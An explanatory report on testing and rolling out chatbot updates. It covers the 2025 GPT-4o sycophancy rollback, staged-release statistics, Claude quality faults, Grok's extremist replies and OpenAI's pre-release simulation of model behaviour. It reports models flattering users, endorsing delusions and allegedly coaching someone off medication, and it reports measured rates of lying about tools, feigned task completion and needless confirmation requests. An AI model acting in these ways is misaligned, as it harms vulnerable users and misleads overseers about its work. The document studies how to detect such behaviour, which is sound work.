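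*Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, cites an analysis of chat logs in which conversations tended to continue longer when the chatbot endorsed a user's delusions. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because long conversations also give a chatbot more chances to endorse delusions. Either way, a metric that rewards long conversations would count these conversations as successes, and for some users that mistake could be serious.

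### One update breaks a feature and another flatters

Suppose a developer tests two updates, each on a million users for a week, with another million as the control group. The main metric is approval, and the only guardrail is the share of users who get an error message. The first update breaks file uploads for some people. The second makes the chatbot more flattering, which pushes a few vulnerable users into a crisis.

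| | Update that breaks uploads | Update that flatters |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 50% → 49% | 50% → 52% |
| Users who get an error message | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.5% |
| Users showing signs of a crisis (not measured) | 0.07% → 0.07% | 0.07% → 0.105% |
| Decision | Reject | Release |

The developer could detect the upload fault with about 600 users per group. The flattering update passes easily, because the rise in approval would be clear with 10,000 users per group and the guardrail metric hasn't changed. Among the million people who tried the update, about 1,050 showed signs of a crisis, compared with 700 in the control group. The developer had almost nine times as many users as it would have needed to detect this increase with a perfect measurement, and enough to detect it even with a classifier that wrongly flags one user in 1,000.

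The developer would have rejected both updates if it had used the crisis rate as a second guardrail. Extending the test from one week to three might not have changed the result, because participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one throughout the three weeks.

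## The GPT-4o update that passed its A/B test

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users in an A/B test liked the new version, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of releasing it to everyone because it flattered people. OpenAI published a short account on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. In November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added details in the New York Times, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

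### The candidate called HH

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They ran an A/B test on some users with the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

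OpenAI lists its usual checks in this order:

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing ("vibe checks") | How the model feels in use | Some testers thought it slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly malicious requests, plus topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to continue |
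| Small A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Sycophancy also violated OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted.

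OpenAI describes a vaguer warning from testers than Hill and Valentino-DeVries do. It says some testers felt that the model was slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

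Both accounts may be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. OpenAI admitted that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. The difference matters because managers can do little about a vague unease, but they can test a complaint about excessive validation by giving the model some bad ideas and counting how often it praises them.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also place the vibe check after the A/B test. Whichever came first, OpenAI had both results when it decided whether to launch. It chose to trust the users' reactions over the testers' impressions and later called this the wrong decision.

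OpenAI had released an update on similar grounds before. Its *Model Release Notes* for August 2024 announced a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, according to experiments and qualitative feedback. The company said it wanted to explain exactly how the answers differed but was still researching how to measure such changes in detail.

### Five days in April

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
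|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The update reaches all users, and complaints begin |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI considers the problem clear and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback finishes |

OpenAI quickly changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and this reduced much of the flattery. But Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, said that system prompts are too blunt to control subtle behaviour reliably. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Tuesday afternoon that it was complete for free users and would hopefully reach paying users later that day, Fortune reported. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls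 back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reported that everyone had the older version by late Tuesday.

Users had posted many examples by then. The chatbot said a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it said a plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. It also praised the clarity of someone pretending to have paranoid delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a user who feigned an eating disorder and received affirmations celebrating hunger. Several of these people were testing the chatbot, so their screenshots don't show how often it harmed anyone.

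OpenAI recognised the problem after about two days at full scale. The A/B test had not revealed it, but neither OpenAI's two accounts nor the New York Times investigation gives the length of the test or the exact number of users, which OpenAI described only as small. If the test lasted a week, which would be ordinary, the full release exposed the fault in less than a third of that time.

The number of users explains some of this. A test on 1% of users would need 200 days to match two days of use at full scale. But the flattery was common, and people complained about it right away, so even a small group must have received a great deal of it. People in an A/B test often don't know that they have a different version, and someone who gets an absurd compliment may laugh and carry on. After the full release, users could compare screenshots, and Altman had alerted them to the change by announcing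 on X that the update had improved the model's personality.

The test result may have been correct, since a majority could have liked the update while a minority saw what was wrong with it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH, but those users may not have been typical. Jang said that some people had appreciated the outgoing, emoji-rich personality, for example when brainstorming. OpenAI did not report that average ratings fell after the release.

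### How feedback shaped the model and then judged it

OpenAI suspected that the sycophancy came from a combination of changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT remembers from a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

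An invented example shows how this can happen. During training, the model writes an honest reply and a flattering one, and the combined reward signals score both. Before the update, the honest reply scores 0.20 points higher. Each change reduces that lead:

| Changes included | Lead of the honest reply |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| User ratings only | 0.08 |
| Memory only | 0.15 |
| Fresher data only | 0.15 |
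| All three | −0.02 |

Engineers who tested each change separately would see the honest reply win every time, but with all three changes combined, the flattering reply wins and reinforcement learning makes similar replies more likely. The real effects may not combine so simply. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, for instance, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The New York Times investigation gives a simpler explanation, that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's longer account was more cautious and called its view an early assessment. The company could have settled the question by retraining the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and comparing the results. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes results from such a test.

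If user ratings were the main cause, the A/B test was a poor way to catch the problem. Suppose, as a simplification, that

rating = usefulness + pleasure at being flattered

An update that makes answers 2 points more useful and no more flattering raises the rating by 2 points. So does an update that makes them 1 point less useful and 3 points more flattering. Training on ratings rewards either change, and either would then pass an A/B test that measures ratings. The result shows that the model has learned to win approval, but not whether it did so through usefulness or flattery.

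Testing several candidates may have made this worse. If the candidates differ in how much they flatter users, a developer that picks the one with the best ratings will tend to pick one that flatters more. The developer may then mistake the high ratings for independent evidence that the model is good, even though it used user approval to train the candidates, choose between them and justify the launch.

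Still, the A/B test added to what training had measured, because it included real conversations with the finished model and tracked usage as well as ratings. A drop in usage had revealed that Meta's chatbot model was over-trained. A similar drop could have revealed the problem with HH if its flattery had driven people away, but HH's users came back more often.

A guardrail metric for fawning replies could have revealed the fault without a large test. If HH had doubled the share of users who received such a reply from 5% to 10%, about 450 users in each group would have been enough to detect the change, assuming a classifier could reliably recognise fawning.

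### What the rollback left in place

The version that OpenAI restored had a milder form of the same fault. On Sunday 27 April, before the rollback began, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these updates included GG, the late-March version that OpenAI then brought back. The company did not want to go back further because GG was better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding.

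*The User Is Always… a Genius!* says instead that OpenAI restored a version from 20 November 2024, which is probably a mistake. OpenAI wrote that it had gone back to the previous version, and its release notes list GPT-4o updates on 29 January and 27 March 2025. The 29 April note says it reverted only "the most recent update", which leaves the March version. That version did not yet have a dated name for outside developers when it came out, so the article may have named the latest version that had one.

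GG also makes the cause harder to explain. If OpenAI first used the new reward signal in the April update, that signal cannot explain why the March version was sycophantic. However, OpenAI said in its shorter account that it also uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models, and it did not limit this to the April update. Earlier versions may therefore have learned from similar ratings in another way.

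OpenAI had seen signs of a more serious problem before it released HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received many strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some of his staff to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet check conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

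The worst cases came to light over months. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and killed himself in April. His parents sued OpenAI in August. By November the New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan also sued. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026), they allege that before their daughter died, GPT-4o gave her a 25-day plan to stop taking her epilepsy medicine and told her to hide it from her doctors.

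These cases don't prove that sycophancy caused the harm, and the lawsuits contain allegations, not findings. HH can explain few of the cases because it was in general use for only about four days, and Raine's conversations about suicide began before HH was released. The public noticed one version's exaggerated flattery within a weekend, but people in crisis were much less likely to post screenshots, and some did not think anything was wrong.

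After releasing its next default model, GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations to estimate how many users might be at risk. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be 560,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week. It found potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot in 0.15%, or 1.2 million people. Some of these people would have been ill without ChatGPT, so the figures don't measure how many people it harmed, but the analysis shows that OpenAI could search for such problems once it decided to.

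### A quick correction or an ignored warning?

About three days passed between the start of the release and the change to the system prompt, which is fast by the standards of most consumer products. OpenAI also argued that its tests cannot catch everything, and that real use helps it spot subtle changes in tone or style. The programmer Simon Willison had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, but in *2nd May 2025* (Willison, 2025) he welcomed the longer account and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

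Comparing the incident to an outage gives OpenAI fair credit for its openness but makes the repair look more complete than it was. When a website goes down, everyone notices, and the previous version usually works. HH's flattery was obvious, but the previous version, GG, which OpenAI put back into service, was also sycophantic. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, wrote that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A more skilful flatterer might not have caused an outcry. GG's history supports this argument, since it had already been in use for about four weeks before HH arrived.

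The case against OpenAI rests mainly on the warning before launch. Georgetown Law concluded from the missing sycophancy test that the company had released the update prematurely. Waiting would have done little harm, because users already had a working model. A test would not have taken long to build either. By the time VentureBeat covered the rollback, an outside developer, Tim Duffy, had already published one called syco-bench.

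In OpenAI's defence, the warning looks clearer in hindsight. If testers find something slightly off about every update, a company that always listened to them would never release anything. OpenAI has not published how often its testers object or how often they turn out to be right. But it could have delayed the launch of HH for a few days to check the specific fault that the Model Behavior team described. The quick rollback limited the damage from HH, but a check before launch would have prevented it and might have drawn attention to GG's milder version of the fault.

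### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looked good and the evidence was only qualitative. Outsiders can hardly check whether it does, because a blocked launch normally leaves no public record. The release notes do show that in June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, this time because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content.

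On 16 March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce a related habit, ending answers with teasers such as "You'll never believe…". HH's testers had complained of similar attempts to keep conversations going. Teasers are much less dangerous than agreeing with someone's delusions, but they suggest that OpenAI's checks still let some attention-seeking behaviour through.

The company also planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases, so that interested users could give feedback before a launch. No such phase appears in its release notes up to August 2026, though it may have run some without announcing them. It used the GPT-5.6 preview in June 2026 to look for security threats instead.

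OpenAI promised to publish known limitations but did so only some of the time. In June 2025 it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice mode could reduce audio quality and occasionally produce sounds resembling adverts or gibberish. The notes on several later changes to personality and style, including one to GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026, list improvements but no drawbacks.

There is better evidence that the models improved. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it sped up work already under way. It later began replaying old conversations through unreleased models. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though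 it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. In October 2025 OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. Platformer reports that OpenAI claimed further gains in how GPT-5.2 handles suicide, self-harm and mental health in the model's safety document.

OpenAI was still dealing with the problem in 2026. In June, 42 state attorneys general demanded its records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). In October, *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article in the Hungarian technology publication PCWPlus, described OpenAI as putting increasing emphasis on making ChatGPT disagree with users when they are wrong.

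Some users wanted the old behaviour back because they found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. OpenAI promised to let people choose between personalities, and by late 2025 the options included "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, some users built their own versions of it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

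OpenAI's promise most relevant to A/B tests was to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. The company had some evidence that frequent use is a poor measure of it. In a month-long study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which began before the April update, 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may have used it more to begin with, but even so, heavy use was not a sign that users were doing well.

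Usage was still a target. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company can pursue such a goal without making its chatbot more flattering if it also has a guardrail metric for sycophancy.

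## Ramp speed, alarms and rollback in updates to live models

OpenAI released its April 2025 GPT-4o update to everyone within two days, which left little time for an alarm to stop it. Before a gradual rollout starts, the developer has to decide each step's share of traffic and duration, which measurements trigger an alarm, and who may stop the release. It also needs to know how fast it can roll back. Google advises engineers to build evaluation into the release process so that a bad result affects the release.

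### Setting the pace

The simplest schedule is fixed, like the seven-day timetable that Apple's App Store offers developers for updates. LinkedIn used to let its staff choose their own steps, and in 2015 they chose more than 300 different sequences. Xu and colleagues found that experiments there took four steps on average, at about six days each, and staff waited about as long at 5% of traffic as at 50%.

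Xu and colleagues thought this was a mistake, because small steps limit damage while the 50% step measures the effect. If a share q of users gets the new version and everyone else keeps the old one, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)). That is about 101 at 1% and 4 at 50%, so one day at 50% is as informative as about 25 days at 1%. The real gap is wider because the same users keep returning, so each extra day adds less information. In a poll, most LinkedIn staff wrongly expected two weeks at 5% to be more likely to give a significant result than one week at 10%.

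LinkedIn's answer was to move through the small steps as fast as the risk allows and then stay at 50% for at least a week. The risk of moving to share q is

R(q) = |δ| × g(r) × h(q)

Here δ is the relative change in a metric and r is the share of users whom the feature affects. The functions g and h return r and q, but never less than a set minimum, so a terrible version counts as risky however few people it reaches. Software checks daily whether R(q) is below a limit chosen by the metric's owners. The check allows up to a 20% chance of promoting a version that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of rejecting a safe one. If the evidence is still unclear after seven days, the software recommends promoting the version.

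Xu and colleagues justify this leniency by saying that LinkedIn can identify bad experiments quickly. They replayed 484 past experiments and found that the software would have promoted 58% of them from the 5% step after one day and made the same recommendation after a week. This supports short steps for faults that LinkedIn's metrics can detect. If a developer's metrics miss a fault, such software would still recommend proceeding after a week.

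*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) bases ramp speed on a budget for harm. The developer chooses the largest total loss it will accept and a small probability of exceeding it. After each step, the algorithm estimates how much of the budget is left and picks the largest next group that is unlikely to use it up. Suppose the budget is 10,000 extra bad answers and the first step has used 2,000. If a pessimistic estimate is one extra bad answer per 100 users, the next step can include at most 800,000 people. The method shares a weakness with LinkedIn's, because a fault that nobody measures does not count against the budget and the algorithm goes straight to 50%.

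Companies also differ in who can stop a release. At LinkedIn, site reliability engineers and other key staff approve the plan in advance, and software carries it out. In the system Zhao and colleagues built at Uber, an alarm pauses the rollout, and either the feature's developers or the software can reverse it.

### Checking the results repeatedly

A developer who wants to stop a bad release early has to keep checking the results, but repeated checks make false alarms more likely with ordinary significance tests. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, note that they can more than double the false-alarm rate in a test with 10,000 observations. A developer who never stops checking is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

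In a study at Netflix, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) showed in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that checking standard tests repeatedly produces many false alarms. They simulated 100 comparisons between identical versions and tested for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. Two standard tests, each with a nominal 5% error rate, raised 64 and 57 false alarms. A sequential test, which accounts for repeated checks, raised none.

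The sequential test that Johari and colleagues recommend tracks a ratio:

Λₙ = ∫ [f_θ(data) / f₀(data)] dH(θ)

The denominator f₀ is the probability of the first n observations if the versions are equally good, and f_θ is their probability if the versions differ by θ. H is the weighting over plausible values of θ. The developer raises an alarm when Λₙ reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% error rate.

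If the versions are equally good, Λₙ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game. However long the game lasts, the gambler still has $1 on average, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. The developer can therefore check after every message and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole rollout. A small difference may take longer to confirm than in a single planned test, but a large one triggers the alarm early.

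At Netflix, the sequential test took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing, and 65 seconds to detect a version that made them start more slowly. The company's previous method would have taken at least 30 minutes. Adobe built similar methods into its commercial testing service, and Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues checked them on thousands of real experiments in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023).

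Two things limit how well this would work for a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues found that the basic test raises too many false alarms if it treats one person's sessions as independent, so the software must correct for this. Messages within one conversation are probably even more alike than one person's sessions. The test also needs an outcome to count. Netflix can record every video that starts, but a chatbot's developer often has no direct record of whether an answer was good.

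Even with a clear measurement, moderate changes take time to detect. In Uber's simulations, hourly software checks took 44 to 63 hours on average to detect a change of about 5% in a measure that averaged 0.7. A busier service would collect the necessary 9,000 to 12,000 sessions much sooner, but more traffic doesn't help with a fault that appears only after users have been exposed to it for days.

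### A one-day step and a three-day fault

Suppose a developer uses Uber's steps of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%, for one day each. The new version has a fault that appears only after three days of use, such as losing track of a long project, and the alarm goes off once enough people have used it that long. The table compares this schedule with one that waits three days at each step. Its unit of use is one day of the whole service's traffic.

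| Share of users who must reach day three | Alarm with one-day steps | Lead time | Use before the alarm | Alarm with three-day steps | Lead time | Use before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | End of day 3 | 1 day | 0.26 days | End of day 3 | 9 days | 0.03 days |
| 5% | End of day 4 | 0 | 0.76 days | End of day 6 | 6 days | 0.18 days |
| 20% | End of day 5 | −1 day | 1.76 days | End of day 9 | 3 days | 0.78 days |

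With one-day steps, the rollout expands faster than evidence accumulates. At the end of day 4, half of all users have the new version, but only 5% have had it for three days. If the alarm needs 20% of users to have had it that long, it comes a day after the release has reached everyone, when no control group is left. LinkedIn sometimes keeps about 5% of users on the old version for a month or more to measure long-term effects, and a chatbot developer could do the same.

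With three-day steps, each group reaches its third day before the next one joins, but the update takes eight days longer to reach everyone, which is a drawback if the update is good.

A one-day rollback, like OpenAI's, raises total use in the top row from 0.26 to 0.46 days with one-day steps and from 0.03 to 0.04 days with three-day steps, if the developer freezes the rollout when the alarm sounds.

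### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made its Claude models give worse answers. Each fault reached only part of the traffic, much as a bad update does early in a rollout, although Anthropic was not testing a new model on a small group. The details come from Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report updated during the investigation, and from news coverage of the company's postmortem, including InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

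| Fault | What it did | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sent some requests to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4: 5 August to 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers | Put odd characters or broken code into answers | Opus 4 and 4.1: 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4: 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler bug | Made the system choose poorer output more often | Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests: 26 August to 5 September |

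The routing error affected a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but its impact grew from 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. By late August, developers were widely sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September and fixed the routing error about 30 days after it began. It thanked users whose detailed reports had helped it isolate the bugs.

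The routing error therefore lasted 24 days while it was small and only six more after it began to grow. This suggests its growth led to its discovery, but the other two faults had started a few days before that growth began and may have caused many of the complaints.

The overlap between the faults contributed to the delay. Anthropic runs Claude on chips made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each fault had different symptoms on different hardware. Two users with the same model could therefore get answers of different quality, and the complaints showed no clear common cause. At first the reports looked like the usual variation in how people judge a chatbot.

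The averages would not have helped much either. Suppose Claude normally succeeds at 60% of tasks, and a fault lowers this to 50% for the requests it affects. By the usual rule for A/B tests, a comparison between affected and unaffected requests needs about 400 in each group. An engineer who doesn't know which requests are affected can compare only the whole service before and after:

| Share of requests affected | Fall in overall success | Requests needed in each period |
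|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | 400 |
| 16% | 1.6 points | 15,000 |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 3.8 million |

The number grows with the square of the dilution. A large service gets millions of requests, but few come with a reliable grade, and week-to-week changes in what people ask could easily move the average by more than 0.1 points.

Anthropic's own evaluations also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Willison (2025), in *17th September 2025*, quotes the company as saying that its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The rules protect users, but they often kept engineers from seeing the bad answers people were complaining about.

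Better testing could have prevented some of these problems. Mike Hearn, a programmer quoted by InfoQ, was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. The compiler bug gave wrong results for particular calculations, so a direct test could have caught it without anyone having to judge the quality of Claude's writing. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places, continuous monitoring and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

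### Claude Code's six weeks of complaints

Something very similar happened half a year later. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
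| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but again found the complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and others felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

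Anthropic promised soak periods (waiting times before a change spreads further), a broader set of evaluations and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version of Claude Code as the public. These measures are sensible, but a gradual rollout would have helped more with some of these faults than with others.

Anthropic lowered the effort setting as a deliberate trade-off and announced the change inside the product. Users soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The company first responded by making the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. A gradual rollout would have affected fewer people, but most of the 34 days passed after the complaints began, while Anthropic tried other remedies.

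The bug was harder to find. The code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, but it kept doing so at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff, and two unrelated experiments then made the problem difficult to reproduce. In a gradual rollout, a general measure of quality would have diluted the fault by including all the sessions that nobody had left idle. A technical alarm might have worked better, because the bug also prevented Claude Code from reusing stored text, and software can count such failures exactly, as Netflix counts videos. Anthropic thinks these failures are why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

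The instruction about length is the strongest argument for a gradual rollout with a control group. It passed weeks of internal testing, but a broader evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic introduced it on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so users who noticed a difference could not tell which change was responsible. If Anthropic had given the instruction to a random half of users, it could have measured the instruction's effect separately from the new model's.

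Gradual rollouts can also add to the confusion. If ten changes are each at a different step, users who compare experiences will disagree even more about what is wrong. Uber runs many rollouts at once but gives each its own control group so that it can trace an alarm to a single feature.

### Sixteen hours of Grok

The failure of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was far easier to see. Grok answers posts publicly on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025 accidentally restored some old instructions. The instructions were to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. Grok then echoed extremist posts, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

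xAI said its staff saw unwanted replies the next morning and immediately began investigating. The company disabled the bot on X after the update had been live for 16 hours. Daily Dot (2025) reported that an antisemitic reply went viral the same day. xAI did not say whether its own monitoring or the public outcry came first.

The cause was harder to identify than the fault. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the preceding weekend xAI had also told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI removed and restored individual lines of the instructions to find those it considered responsible, but it could switch the bot off to stop the harm before finishing that search.

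A small first step would probably have helped here. One reply praising Hitler is enough to justify an alarm, so a 1% step could have revealed the fault after a hundredth as many replies. Finding the fault might have taken longer, though, and people who tried to reproduce the behaviour would mostly have reached the old version. Software that scanned Grok's replies for hate speech could have made up for this.

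### Crashes take minutes, declines take weeks

Anthropic has also resolved outages much faster than declines in quality. On 14 December 2025, a misconfiguration caused errors across several Claude models, and *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) records a full recovery 72 minutes after the first public notice. The following month, two incidents caused about two hours of errors in Opus 4.5. In the second, Anthropic had a fix in place 12 minutes after its first notice, according to its *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026). The routing error and the first two Claude Code faults, by contrast, lasted between 15 and 34 days. Outages also get more urgent attention, but engineers can hardly respond to a decline in quality before they are sure it exists.

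For faults like the errors of December and January, a small first step has almost no downside, because an automatic alarm can go off while 99% of users still have the old version. Whether a small step also reveals a decline in quality depends on how many people the decline affects and how well the developer can measure it. Suppose a million people use a coding agent each day, about half of them succeed at their task, and the developer can grade every result. If an update lowers everyone's success rate by 3 percentage points, detecting the drop takes about 4,400 users per group, and a 1% step supplies 10,000 in a day. If the update affects only one user in ten this way, the average falls by 0.3 points and each group needs about 440,000 users. A 50% step still supplies that many in a day, but a 1% step would take 44 days, even if each day brought new users.

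If a day or two at 1% passes without an alarm, a developer may think the version is safe even when the test could not have revealed the problem. Xu and colleagues advise moving on quickly and measuring at 50%. That makes sense for a modest decline in coding, since the developer can reverse it and most users will lose only some time. It is a bad way to discover that a chatbot encourages a few people's delusions, because the 1% step may include too few of those people to trigger an alarm and the 50% step would expose half of them to the fault.

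## Replaying past conversations, and what live users add

A staged rollout shows a new version's bad replies to real people, even if its first step is small. Deployment simulation avoids this by giving the unreleased model messages that people already sent to an older model, so only the developer sees the answers. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published a detailed test of the method in June 2026.

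### From an old conversation to a forecast

A deployment simulation has five steps:

1. The developer picks random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The unreleased model answers the message.
3. Software searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer did not know about.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the developer writes instructions for a grader (another model that judges the answers) and then freezes them. The share of answers that the grader flags is the forecast.
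5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the results with the forecasts.

If a user asked the current model for a household budget and then asked it to add the rent, the new model would see both requests and the current model's budget, and would write only the answer to the second request.

Forecasts can be too high or too low, so Williams and colleagues measure the error as a ratio:

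error = max(forecast / actual rate, actual rate / forecast)

If 10 in 100,000 answers are bad, forecasts of 20 and 5 both have an error of 2.

The test used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before they answer. It tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as pretending to have finished a task.

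OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and Temporary Chats. People may prefer Temporary Chats for their most sensitive questions, so the sample could under-represent conversations where a bad answer would do the most harm.

Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. GPT-5.4 was a stricter test because they registered their forecasts without knowing the results. They registered the first set before the model's release, then improved the simulation and registered a new set on 20 April 2026, after the release but the day before they looked at the real traffic. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures for competing methods, and both corrections made those methods look better.

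### How accurate the forecasts were

Before a release, a developer mainly wants to know which problems will get worse. OpenAI's existing tests use challenging prompts, which are past user messages that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the simulation on nine kinds of harmful content over three releases. In 13 cases, the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

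Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the simulation was right in all five cases where only one method was. The challenging prompts were wrong in six cases, three of which concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so they could not reveal a change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

The forecasts of actual rates had a median error of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For GPT-5.4, some were much better than others. The table gives rates per 100,000 answers:

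| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools or their results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
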